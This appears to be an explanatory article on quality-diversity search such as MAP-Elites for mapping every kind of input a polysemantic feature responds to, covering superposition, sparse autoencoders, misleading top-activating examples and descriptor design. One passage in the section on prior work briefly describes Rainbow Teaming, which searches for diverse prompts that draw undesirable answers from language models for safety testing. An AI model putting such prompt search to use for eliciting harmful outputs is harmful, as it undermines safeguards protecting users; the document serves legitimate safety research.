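# Quality-diversity search for mapping everything a polysemantic feature responds to

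## What a polysemantic feature responds to, and what its strongest examples hide

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. To find out what one of a network's thousands or millions of internal quantities does, they usually look at the few inputs that drive it highest. Those inputs may all be of one kind even if the quantity also responds to several others. Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that collect many strong solutions of different kinds, whereas ordinary optimisation returns one best solution. If such a search could find the strongest input of every kind, it could map everything the quantity responds to.

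A *feature* is any quantity inside a network that has one value per input. The value for input x is written f(x). The input can be an image, a text, or one token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. A single neuron is a feature, and so is a direction. For a direction, the activations of a layer form a list of numbers h(x), and the dot product of h(x) with a fixed list v measures how far the activations point along v. If a feature has a value at every position of an image or text, the researcher reduces these to one number, such as their mean or maximum. Many papers also use "feature" for a property of the input, such as "contains a dog", which is called a *concept* here.

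The *activation set* of a feature at a threshold t is the set of all inputs with f(x) ≥ t. Lowering t makes the set larger. Its members usually fall into groups of similar inputs, called *modes*. The *top mode* is the one with the strongest activations. The number of modes depends on how similar two inputs must be to share one, so a count means little unless that criterion is stated.

A *polysemantic* feature responds to several unrelated kinds of input. AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, gives the example of an image neuron that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When researchers generated many strongly activating images for neurons like this one, they got only cats and cars. If the neuron were responding to something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, other sleek things like snakes and ferrets should have appeared too. In *Understanding AI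 from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the neuron's activation shift the network's behaviour for both concepts. Testing this takes a separate experiment, because a set of activating inputs can show only what a feature responds to, not what the network does with the response.

### Why one feature responds to several things

The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four,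 as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon produces modes of different heights. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. A feature aligned with concept A's arrow outputs 10 when A alone is present at strength 10. If A is absent and one of its two neighbours is present at strength 10, the feature still outputs about 3.1. The other two arrows are 144° from A's, so their concepts produce a negative number, which the network's ReLU replaces with zero. The feature therefore has one strong mode, for A, and two weak ones, for concepts unrelated to A.

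Networks can tolerate this interference as long as concepts rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest case, in which two concepts are stored as opposite directions on a line. A ReLU recovers both correctly unless both are present, which happens in one of every 10,000 inputs if each concept appears independently in 1% of them. Larger layers also have far more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

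Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that two concepts stored at right angles also look tangled if their directions are at 45° to the neuron axes, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. In the rotated case, one of the neurons rises by the same amount for either concept, so its strongest examples should show both. Partial overlap, as in the pentagon, produces a strong mode and a weak one, and the strongest examples miss the weak one.

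### Sparse autoencoders, and why they do not settle the matter

If neurons mix concepts, better features may exist. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to represent the first network's activations with a few active units out of many. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, whose entries are the *latents*. Its decoder adds up one fixed direction per active latent to approximate h as ĥ. The classic training objective minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents that drives most of them to zero. Newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents, with k commonly between 32 and 150. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that early SAEs on a small language model yielded latents with clear meanings, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers".

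However, that objective rewards good reconstruction with few active units, which can favour latents that mix concepts. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give the example of a single "red triangle" latent, which represents a red triangle with fewer active units than separate "red" and "triangle" latents. An SAE merges concepts that tend to occur together if it has too few latents or allows too few to be active at once. Shi and colleagues cite work concluding that many commonly used SAEs set the number of active latents too low. They also describe a second SAE that researchers trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. It accounted for 55% of the variance in those directions using about four components for each. This result hints at mixing, but it isn't direct evidence of which texts activate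 the latents, because the experiment examined only the decoder's weights.

SAEs also have the opposite defect, *absorption*, in which a latent fails to activate on inputs it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues describe a latent for female names that becomes "all female names except Lily" once a separate Lily latent exists. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, a latent for words beginning with S stays at zero on "short" because a latent specific to that word activates instead. The S latent's strongest examples still look clean, so a feature's strongest examples can hide the inputs it misses as well as the other inputs it responds to.

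### Strongest examples and automatic labels

In practice, people describe a feature by its *top-activating examples*. They run a dataset through the network and read the ten or twenty inputs with the highest f(x). Millions of latents are too many for people to label this way, so a language model does it. In the basic method that Peng and colleagues describe, the labelling model receives texts with high values and texts with low values, and names the concept that the high-value texts share. To score the label, a language model marks which texts in a further set contain the concept, and the researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's real values.

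Here is an invented feature that defeats the procedure. In a dataset of 100,000 texts it responds to three kinds:

| Mode | Texts | Range of f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Tide tables | 200, of which 60 exceed 6 | 4 to 10 |
| Recipes for rye bread | 400, of which 300 exceed 3 | 2 to 6 |
| Printer error messages | 2,000 | 1 to 3 |

The top 20 texts are all tide tables, and so are the top 60. The first printer message cannot appear before rank 501, after 200 tide tables and 300 recipes. In general, the top k examples all come from the top mode whenever at least k of its members in the dataset exceed the peak of every other mode. If the dataset had held only five tide tables, recipes would have appeared in the top 20. The kinds of text in the list therefore depend on how common each kind is in the dataset, as well as on the feature.

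The label "tide tables" would also score well. Suppose the test set holds ten tide tables and twenty texts drawn at random. Only 2.4% of the dataset is about bread or printers, so in about 60% of such test sets the random texts include neither, and the label looks perfect. A better labelling model would not help, since it would be given the same twenty tide tables. Better sampling might help, and PRISM attempts this by clustering a feature's activating texts before labelling them.

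*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) examined neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 across their full range of activation. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and dog-like animals. Labelling methods that used only the most strongly activating images missed the dogs. Neuron 140 responds to different kinds of bird at different activation levels, so several modes need not mean several unrelated concepts.

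Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much the weaker activations matter by setting each neuron to zero in turn and recording how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image of a standard test set. The 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for an average of 0.258% of its total effect, the top 100 for about 1.5%, and the top tenth of all images for 31%. Strong activations have more effect per image, roughly nine times the average for the top 15, but there are very few of them. The measure adds up changes regardless of sign, so many tiny shifts that might cancel out still count towards the total.

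Automatic labels have also done poorly on causal tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used labels written by GPT-4 to choose which neurons to intervene on. On most tasks, intervening on these neurons changed the model's behaviour about as much as intervening on random ones. Numerical expressions were the one exception. Good scores on automated labelling are also too easy to get. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with some parts frozen at or near their random starting values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

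### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration that a neuron's strongest examples can mislead. The researchers ran BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the 768 neurons in the final layer at the special token that opens the sentence. For each neuron they chose to examine, they read the ten sentences from each source that activated it most strongly.

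Neuron 221's strongest examples showed a different pattern in each of three text sources, and any one source alone would have supported a confident label. On Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they were sentences that described historical events and opened with a date. In the novels, they described people pulling out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie.

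To test how general this was, pairs of annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a random draw or a list of strongest examples. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Across the four sources, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. But in a further control, both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activation space, which nobody would expect to mean anything in particular.

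Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The sources occupy regions of BERT's activation space different enough that a linear classifier can tell them apart. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction lands in some cluster of related sentences. Finally, people see patterns readily, with one annotator reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

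Random directions produce examples that are just as coherent, so much of the coherence comes from the representation space and the datasets, and the examples don't show that neuron 221 has three distinct meanings. Some directions did behave consistently across datasets. The researchers checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. That is a small share, but chance alone would give 1.7% in just one dataset.

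Pooling the sources would not have solved the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared sources two at a time, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every sentence on one list had a higher activation than every sentence on the other, so a pooled top ten would have left out the weaker source's pattern.

### Most, at all, or in ordinary use

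"What does this feature respond to?" can mean three different things, and the invented feature answers each differently.

In the dataset, tide tables activate the feature most. Over all possible inputs, something else may activate it more, perhaps a string of nonsense that an optimiser finds and no person would write.

The activation set is everything that activates the feature at all. At a threshold of 1, it includes tide tables, rye bread and printer errors, plus any activating inputs that the dataset lacks. One example is enough to establish a mode, but a failed search doesn't rule out modes elsewhere. Archive search, which stores the best input found in each of many regions, is one way to explore the activation set.

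In ordinary use, the feature activates mostly on printer errors, which make up 2,000 of the 2,600 activating texts. This mix depends on the source of inputs, so the source has to be stated. If the network read only cookbooks, the mix would be different.

All of this also applies to probes and reward models, because they give one number per input and so have activation sets and modes. A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that reads a concept such as deception from a model's activations and returns a score. A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the model or to pick its best output. If a probe is used as an alarm, its activation set at the alarm threshold is the set of inputs that trigger it, including false alarms. The number of false alarms each day depends on the inputs the probe receives in ordinary use. The extremes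 matter more for a reward model, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that nobody thought to check.

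## How an archive search works, step by step

Archive search keeps the strongest input found of each kind. It comes from evolutionary computation, where programs improve candidate solutions by changing them at random and keeping the better ones. Researchers developed it after finding that always keeping the higher-scoring candidates can be a poor way to reach the best solution.

### From novelty search to local competition

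Sometimes the route to a good solution passes through worse ones, and a search that accepts only improvements never takes it. Researchers call such problems *deceptive*. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare them to a Chinese finger trap, where you must push your fingers together before you can pull them out, even though pushing seems to trap them more tightly.

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, *novelty search*, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The experimenter chooses what to measure about a candidate's behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. To score a candidate x, the algorithm finds its k nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μₖ among the current candidates and an archive of earlier novel ones, and averages the distances to them:

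ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Candidates with a high ρ become the parents of the next round. Those whose ρ exceeds a set threshold also join the archive, so the search doesn't keep revisiting the same places.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. One search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal. The other, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing far from where earlier robots had finished. In 39 of 40 runs in the harder maze, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal. The goal-directed search succeeded in 3 runs and a control that picked parents at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness to the goal didn't help in that maze.

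Novelty search did badly after the researchers removed two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could then earn a high ρ by wandering off in any direction, and only 5 of 100 runs solved the maze, compared with 2 for the goal-directed search. The space of possible texts is also unbounded, and most strings would not activate a given feature, so a search for activating inputs has to reward activation as well as difference.

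Lehman and Stanley combined the two rewards in a second algorithm, novelty search with local competition, which compares a candidate's performance only with that of its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. The invented feature from the previous section responds to tide tables, rye bread recipes and printer errors. A recipe with an activation of 6 would be compared with other recipes, so a tide table with an activation of 10 could not displace it.

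*Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes the general aim as dividing the space of behaviours into niches and finding the best candidate in each, with all niches treated as equally important. Some older methods also return several solutions but give priority to higher-scoring regions, which for a polysemantic feature would bring back the bias towards the top mode.

### The MAP-Elites algorithm

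MAP-Elites pursues the same aim with less machinery. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replace the distance calculations with a fixed grid. The user supplies a score and a *behaviour descriptor*, which is a short list of measured properties, and divides the range of each property into intervals or categories. Each combination is a cell. The algorithm then runs as follows:

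1. Generate a set of starting inputs and put each one in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
2. Pick one of the stored inputs, the *elites*, at random. Every elite has the same chance.
3. Make a copy of it and alter the copy.
4. Score the copy.
5. Compute the copy's descriptor, which decides the cell it belongs to.
6. If that cell is empty, store the copy there. If the copy beats the cell's elite, replace the elite. Otherwise, discard the copy.
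7. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A candidate competes only with the current elite of its own cell, and the best score in a cell never falls.

In one of Mouret and Clune's tests, small neural networks had to detect objects on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid had 512 × 512 cells, arranged by connection cost and by how far a network divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than ordinary evolution, novelty search with local competition or random sampling, and on average it put better networks in them. It also found the best single network, although that was ordinary evolution's only goal. Random sampling filled the second most cells. It probably beat ordinary evolution because ordinary evolution mostly tries variations of the best solutions so far.

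Mouret and Clune released the paper as a preliminary draft and warned that the numbers might change. Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues later got a similar result in a different setting, modular robotics. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020), they compared three algorithms, and MAP-Elites produced both the best and the most varied robots.

A cell can stay empty because no input belongs there, just as physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight, or because the search never produced an input that does. The archive alone doesn't show which is the case.

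### The same steps for a language-model feature

For a feature f inside a language model, each input x is a text, and its score is the activation f(x), such as the feature's highest value at any token. Scoring a text takes one run of the model. Most texts leave an SAE latent at exactly zero, so their scores don't distinguish texts that nearly activate it from texts that come nowhere close. The latent's value before the ReLU or threshold still varies among those texts, so it makes a better score.

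The feature's top-activating examples, ordinary texts from the dataset, and some texts that a language model writes for each cell make better starting inputs than random strings. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites to evolve training questions for a language model, also starts from a set of seed items.

The two main ways to alter a text are to swap, insert or delete single tokens, and to ask a language model for a rewrite, for instance one that keeps the layout and changes the subject. *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity* (2024) extends the second approach by showing a language model examples from the archive and having it propose a new candidate.

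How quickly the search explores depends on the size of each alteration relative to the cells. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (2017) found that MAP-Elites explored slowly on a simple one-dimensional problem. With large cells, a small change seldom reached a new cell, and with small cells, the algorithm seldom picked one of the few elites at the edge of the explored region. When each cell is a topic, a token swap is a very small change. Turning a bread recipe into a tide table takes dozens of swaps, and most of the texts in between are nonsense. A language model can change the topic in one rewrite, while token swaps are better suited to improving a text within its cell.

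Without a further rule, the search would probably fill up with gibberish that happens to activate the feature. *ContextBench* (2025) notes that Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a common method for optimising prompts, can find inputs that maximise the activation of chosen neurons but doesn't keep those inputs fluent. The usual remedy is to limit *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. At a perplexity of 100, the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) ran an evolutionary search on six neurons of Pythia-12B, an open language model, and reported the strongest prompt with a perplexity below 100 for each neuron.

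A fluency limit can also remove real modes. The digits in a tide table are hard to predict, so a strict limit might reject the strongest texts for the invented feature. Running the search with and without the limit would show whether this happens.

The descriptor might record a text's topic and form, as judged by a classifier or a language model. The archive can show only differences in the chosen properties, and the next section discusses that choice.

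Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if one could move directly from cell to cell and work through them in turn. That isn't possible with robots, because nobody can specify a height and a weight and get back the blueprint of the fastest such robot. The case for MAP-Elites is weaker for text, because a language model can write a conversation about football on request. Filling a cell with text is therefore fairly easy, and most of the effort goes into finding the text in that cell that activates the feature most strongly.

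### A worked example on twelve cells

Suppose the archive for the invented feature has four topics and three text forms, which makes 12 cells. To enter, a text must have an activation of at least 1 and pass the fluency limit. After a few hundred candidates, the archive looks like this:

| Topic | Table or list | Instructions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tides | 10.2 | – | 8.7 |
| Bread | 5.0 | 6.1 | – |
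| Printers | – | 3.4 | – |
| Football | – | – | – |

Five of the 12 cells hold a text, and the scores sum to 33.4. Researchers call the share of filled cells the *coverage* and the sum of the scores the *QD-score*. The highest scores slightly exceed the dataset's peaks of 10, 6 and 3 because the search can produce texts that the dataset lacks. Cells and modes do not match one to one; for example, the two tide cells may well belong to the same mode.

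Four more candidates arrive:

- A reworded bread recipe scores 6.8. It replaces the recipe at 6.1, and the sum rises to 34.1.
- A language model rewrites the tide table as a football league table, which scores 1.9. It opens a sixth cell, and the sum rises to 36.0.
- A new conversation about tides scores 8.1. The algorithm discards it because that cell already holds 8.7, even though 8.1 is higher than any score for bread, printers or football.
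- A string of nonsense about tides scores 14 and fails the fluency limit, so it never enters.

The league table is the most informative of the four because it suggests that the feature responds weakly to columns of figures on any subject. A researcher could check this with tables on other subjects.

The minimum activation of 1 is an addition to standard MAP-Elites, which accepts anything into an empty cell. Under the standard rule, any text about football would fill an empty football cell, even if it didn't activate the feature, and the archive would soon be full. Full coverage would mean only that the search had written a text of every kind. However, the minimum discards weakly activating texts that could have led to stronger ones.

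### Why weak inputs are worth keeping

A search that kept only the best input would have ended this example with the tide table at 10.2. It would have discarded the recipes and printer instructions it generated along the way, and it might not even have reached the tide table.

Suppose the search starts from the bread recipe, which scores 6.1. One alteration turns the recipe into a baker's timetable, with times in one column and tasks in the other. The timetable scores only 5.0, so a best-only search rejects it and keeps altering recipes. MAP-Elites keeps the timetable because it belongs in a different cell from a set of instructions. A later alteration replaces "first proof" and "bake" with "low water" and "high water", producing a tide table that scores 10.2. The timetable was a *stepping stone*, a weak input in one cell that a small change can turn into a strong input in another.

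Ancestries show that this happens in practice. When Mouret and Clune traced the parents of their elites, most parents came from nearby cells, and none of those sampled came from more than halfway across the map. But over many generations, lineages often took long paths through very different regions. In *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023), candidates are scored on a different set of objectives in each cell. With five objectives per cell, a final solution's ancestors had passed through almost half of all the cells on average.

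*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) found that, in a search for new sounds, almost every new elite descended from an elite in another cell, compared with 63.2% in earlier work on sounds.

These counts show that candidates move between cells, but not that the search would have failed without the moves. Better evidence comes from an experiment cited by Mouret and Clune, in which a shared archive found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. Nordmoen and colleagues also report a strong correlation between how varied a robot's ancestors were and how well the best robots performed. None of this work involved the internal features of a language model, so it is an open question how often weak texts lead to strong ones in that setting.

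A recent experiment on language-model features shows what a search for the single best text can miss. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction in Qwen3.6-27B. The reward measured how closely Qwen's activations aligned with that direction at the text's best-aligned token. It scored each text separately, with no bonus for differing from the others.

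The method generated eight texts for each of 512 SAE latents that it had not trained on. For 89% of the latents, at least one of the eight texts activated the latent. For about 30%, the best of the eight activated the latent more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

However, the eight texts were often very similar. A measure that estimates how many distinct texts a set contains gave 2.2 for the generated texts and 2.9 for texts from the corpus. This similarity made the labels less complete. Labels written from generated texts covered only 38% of the other passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% for labels written from corpus texts.

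De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of any reward for diversity. They also tried selecting the most varied of the generated texts instead of the strongest, but this did not close the gap. That suggests the search itself has to encourage variety, as an archive search does, because selecting afterwards can't recover kinds of text that the search never produced.

### Smarter alterations

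Random changes rarely help when a candidate consists of very many numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, so several variants of MAP-Elites use past results to choose better changes.

Covariance-matrix variants, such as CMA-ME, draw new candidates from a bell-shaped cloud around a current position. They then update the covariance matrix, a table of numbers that describes the cloud's shape, and move the cloud's centre, so that the cloud shifts and stretches towards the candidates that opened new cells or improved old ones. Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, evolve large neural networks with a related technique. Their technique, called evolution strategies, tries many small random changes at once and combines them according to how well each scored.

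Gradient-based variants estimate which direction of change would raise the score and move that way. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) applies this to robot controllers. The method matched or beat the best existing methods of its type on all six tasks tested.

Tokens are separate symbols, so a search cannot move a text slightly in some direction as it can move a weight. It could apply these methods to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the result may not correspond to any real text. Gradients can still be used to find token swaps that are likely to raise an activation, as the prompt methods discussed later for Gemma 2 2B do.

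Another idea from Janmohamed and colleagues is easier to apply to text. Their archive scores solutions on several objectives, and each cell keeps the solutions that no other beats on one objective without doing worse on another. If the objectives were activation and fluency, a cell could hold both a garbled text that activates the feature strongly and a readable one that activates it less, so nobody would have to set a perplexity limit in advance. *Fluent dreaming for language models* reports this kind of trade-off for each neuron, but doesn't use cells to separate topics.

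### Choosing which elites to alter

MAP-Elites picks parents with equal probability, which looks wasteful if some are more likely than others to have successful offspring. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, including favouring parents whose earlier offspring survived. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it works better to favour parents that look promising before they have any offspring.

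They first looked for signs that a parent's offspring would last, including how many generations of ancestors the parent had. On all three of their tasks, parents with longer ancestries were more likely to have offspring that remained in the archive 1,000 generations later, although parents with shorter ancestries were more likely to have offspring that entered it at all.

Then they changed the selection rule on one of the tasks, a simulated walking robot. The new rule ranked parents by a chosen sign and favored the higher-ranked ones, and a setting τ controlled how strongly. The top-ranked parent was exp(1/τ) times as likely to be picked as the bottom-ranked one, which is about 7 times at τ = 0.5 and about 22,000 times at τ = 0.1.

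Moderately favouring high-scoring parents, at τ = 0.5, gave almost the same QD-score as giving all parents equal chances (4.04 million against 4.02 million in the largest archive). Strongly favouring them, at τ = 0.1, cut the QD-score by 64% in that archive and by 44% in a smaller one. Coverage fell from nearly 100% to 52%, while the best score in the archive hardly changed. Favouring parents with either long or short ancestries gave results indistinguishable from equal chances.

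The archive in these experiments, which had no cells, kept solutions whose behaviour was far from that of any other solution that scored as well or better. Calamita and colleagues also tested the new selection rule on only one task, so the result may not hold for every archive.

Still, the way the strong preference failed should worry anyone mapping a polysemantic feature. Favouring texts with high activation, the obvious sign of promise, would concentrate most of the search on the top mode. The search would still find a tide table that strongly activates the feature, so a researcher who checked only the highest activation would not notice the problem. If every text in the archive has an equal chance of being chosen, the printer instructions, with an activation of 3.4, become a parent as often as the tide table, with 10.2.

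### No direct study yet

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this kind of archive search on a feature inside a language model, but researchers have built most of the parts for other purposes.

Researchers have run MAP-Elites on text using scores based on a model's outputs rather than its internals. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) evolved prompts and scored them by how well a language model performed a task with them. MAP-Elites filled more than 60% of the grid with good prompts in 21 of 28 runs, compared with 6 for random search, although the difference was statistically significant on only two tasks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents Rainbow Teaming, which searches for many different prompts that draw undesirable answers from a language model and scores the prompts by those answers. Researchers have used it to test and improve the safety of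 Meta's Llama 3 models.

Other methods, such as the one in *Fluent dreaming for language models* and the generator by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, optimise text for a feature but don't sort the results by kind. *ADAPT* (2026) comes closer to an archive, since it spreads its prompts for an SAE latent across several groups.

A third line of work separates a feature's modes but does not search for the strongest input in each. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of several kinds and groups candidate explanations by kind. It then improves the explanations by trial and error, whereas an archive search would improve the texts. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) writes new test texts and keeps several rival explanations of a feature. It labels the feature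 polysemantic if different explanations do about equally well.

Replacing the score in Rainbow Teaming with a feature's activation would not take much engineering, but it is less clear whether the result would be worth the effort. A simpler alternative is to have a language model write a few hundred texts for every cell and keep those that activate the feature most strongly, with no evolution. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of model runs. It would also need a feature whose modes are known beforehand, which a researcher could build by taking the maximum activation across three SAE latents with clear and unrelated meanings.

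## Deciding which inputs count as different, and measuring how much has been found

In an archive search, inputs compete only with others in the same cell, so the behaviour descriptor determines which discoveries the search keeps. A poor descriptor can put two modes in the same cell, and the search may then discard one it had already found. The descriptor also sets the number of cells, so a claim to have covered half of them is hard to interpret without knowing what the cells represent.

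### When two modes share a cell

The previous section's archive sorted texts for the invented feature by topic and form. Suppose a researcher sorts them by language and length instead, and the feature also responds to French texts about tides. The finished archive might look like this:

| Language | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| English | Message about tides, 8.7 | Tide table, 10.2 |
| French | Message about tides, 7.9 | Tide table, 9.5 |

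The search may well have generated a bread recipe that scored 6.8 and printer instructions that scored 3.4. Both would have fallen in English cells where texts about tides scored higher, so the archive has no record of them.

This archive lost two of the three modes, yet it does better on both of the usual measures. All four of its cells are full, whereas the archive sorted by topic and form filled 6 of 12. Its scores sum to 36.3, against 36.0 for the other archive.

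A simple precaution is to log every text that reaches the activation threshold, including discarded ones, and group them by similarity afterwards. This recovers only part of the loss, because discarded texts never become parents and the search hardly explores around them. Keeping several texts per cell, or repeating the run with a different descriptor, also helps the search explore those areas.

Smaller cells make collisions rarer, but then one mode spreads over many cells and the search spends its budget on each of them.

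### Axes chosen by hand

The simplest descriptor uses properties that a person has named, such as topic, language and length. The resulting map is easy to read, but it grows quickly because the number of cells is the product of the divisions on each axis. Fifty topics, ten languages, five lengths and six forms make 15,000 cells. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, note that, for this reason, researchers had used MAP-Elites with only two to six axes.

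Such a grid cannot separate inputs that differ only in a property nobody chose as an axis. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, give the example of a robot that pushes an object. If the descriptor is the object's final position, two very different paths to the same spot count as the same behaviour. This is a problem for polysemantic features because the unrelated things they respond to are hard to guess in advance, and few people would think to include an axis for double spaces or second-person sentences.

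A language model can suggest descriptor axes, but its suggestions need testing. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports that it is easy to get a language model to suggest descriptors that seem relevant, but harder to get one that both helps the search explore and produces useful variety. The method therefore samples many candidates.

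### Categories judged by a language model

Some properties, such as genre and tone, are easy to name but hard to compute. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model to judge them. For short stories, the researchers asked the model whether a text was romance or horror, for example, and used the probabilities of the two answers to place the text on an axis with 20 bins. They made the bins narrower towards the ends because equal steps in the model's output did not match equal changes in the stories. For poems, GPT-4 chose the closest of five genres and of five tones, which gave 25 cells.

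The judge model was fairly accurate when compared with six human annotators. Two annotators read each generated text and assigned it to one of two categories or marked it neutral. The model agreed with a human annotator 73% of the time, as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. When both annotators chose the same non-neutral label, the model agreed 95% of the time.

Still, when an archive search scores texts by a feature's activation, it magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge mislabels one in 50 texts about tides as texts about bread. A search that writes 500 texts about tides then puts about ten of them in the bread cells, where a tide text scoring 9 displaces a recipe scoring 6.8. Even a low error rate can fill the other modes' cells with mislabeled texts from the mode with the highest activations. A second judge that relabels the final elites would expose this,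 but recovering the displaced recipes would require the log.

A fixed list of categories also forces every text into one of them. If the only genres are haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn, the judge files a free-verse poem under whichever seems closest. An "other" category makes such cases visible, but all the texts in it still compete for the same cell.

The judge classifies inputs only along the axes it is given. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* points out that a search over genres would not explore first-person and third-person narration unless someone added point of view as an axis.

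### Regions of an embedding space

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. CVT-MAP-Elites, an algorithm by Vassiliades and colleagues, can divide the space of such lists into a fixed number of cells, k, however many dimensions the space has. It scatters k centres and a much larger number of sample points through the space, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. Each new candidate belongs to the cell whose centre is nearest. This removes the need to name the categories in advance, though someone has to work out afterwards what each cell contains.

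If the sample points are drawn evenly from the whole space, most centres may end up where no real text lies. Grillotti and Cully describe the same problem with photographs, which are such a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations that they all fall into a few cells. Using the embeddings of real texts as sample points avoids this, but common kinds of text then get many small cells while rare kinds share large ones. A rare mode is therefore more likely to land in the same cell as another mode.

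Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) point out in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* that when the number of cells is fixed, each cell's volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and large cells slow exploration.

The alternative is to shrink the embedding first. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) reduce a sentence embedding from 768 numbers to two. They also add directly measured properties, which are sentiment, formality and readability for creative writing, and complexity, length and programming style for programs. On programming problems, the combined descriptor gave a QD-score of 26.3, compared with 21.4 for the embedding alone and 19.2 for the measured properties alone. This suggests that each part catches differences the other misses, although if each version was scored on its own grid, the grids could account for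 some of the gap.

Reducing 768 numbers to two inevitably places some unrelated texts close together. An embedding also cannot separate texts that differ only in something its model does not encode. If it mainly encodes subject matter, for example, a tide table and an essay on tides may fall in the same cell.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* also tested embeddings in place of the language-model judge. People rated the resulting texts lower, and the highest-scoring ones were often near-copies of the sentence that defined the goal. But the embeddings supplied both the quality score and the descriptor, and they agreed with people on the category labels only slightly less than the judge did, so most of the drop in quality probably came from the score. That is less of a concern here, because the feature itself supplies the score.

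### Descriptors learned during the search

A program can also learn the descriptor from the search's own results. Grillotti and Cully's AURORA algorithm trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them, on data from the stored solutions. Those numbers serve as the descriptor. AURORA retrains the network at growing intervals, for instance in rounds 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150, and recomputes every stored descriptor each time. On three simulated robot tasks, it performed about as well as searches that used hand-made descriptors, and it found kinds of variety that those descriptors did not capture.

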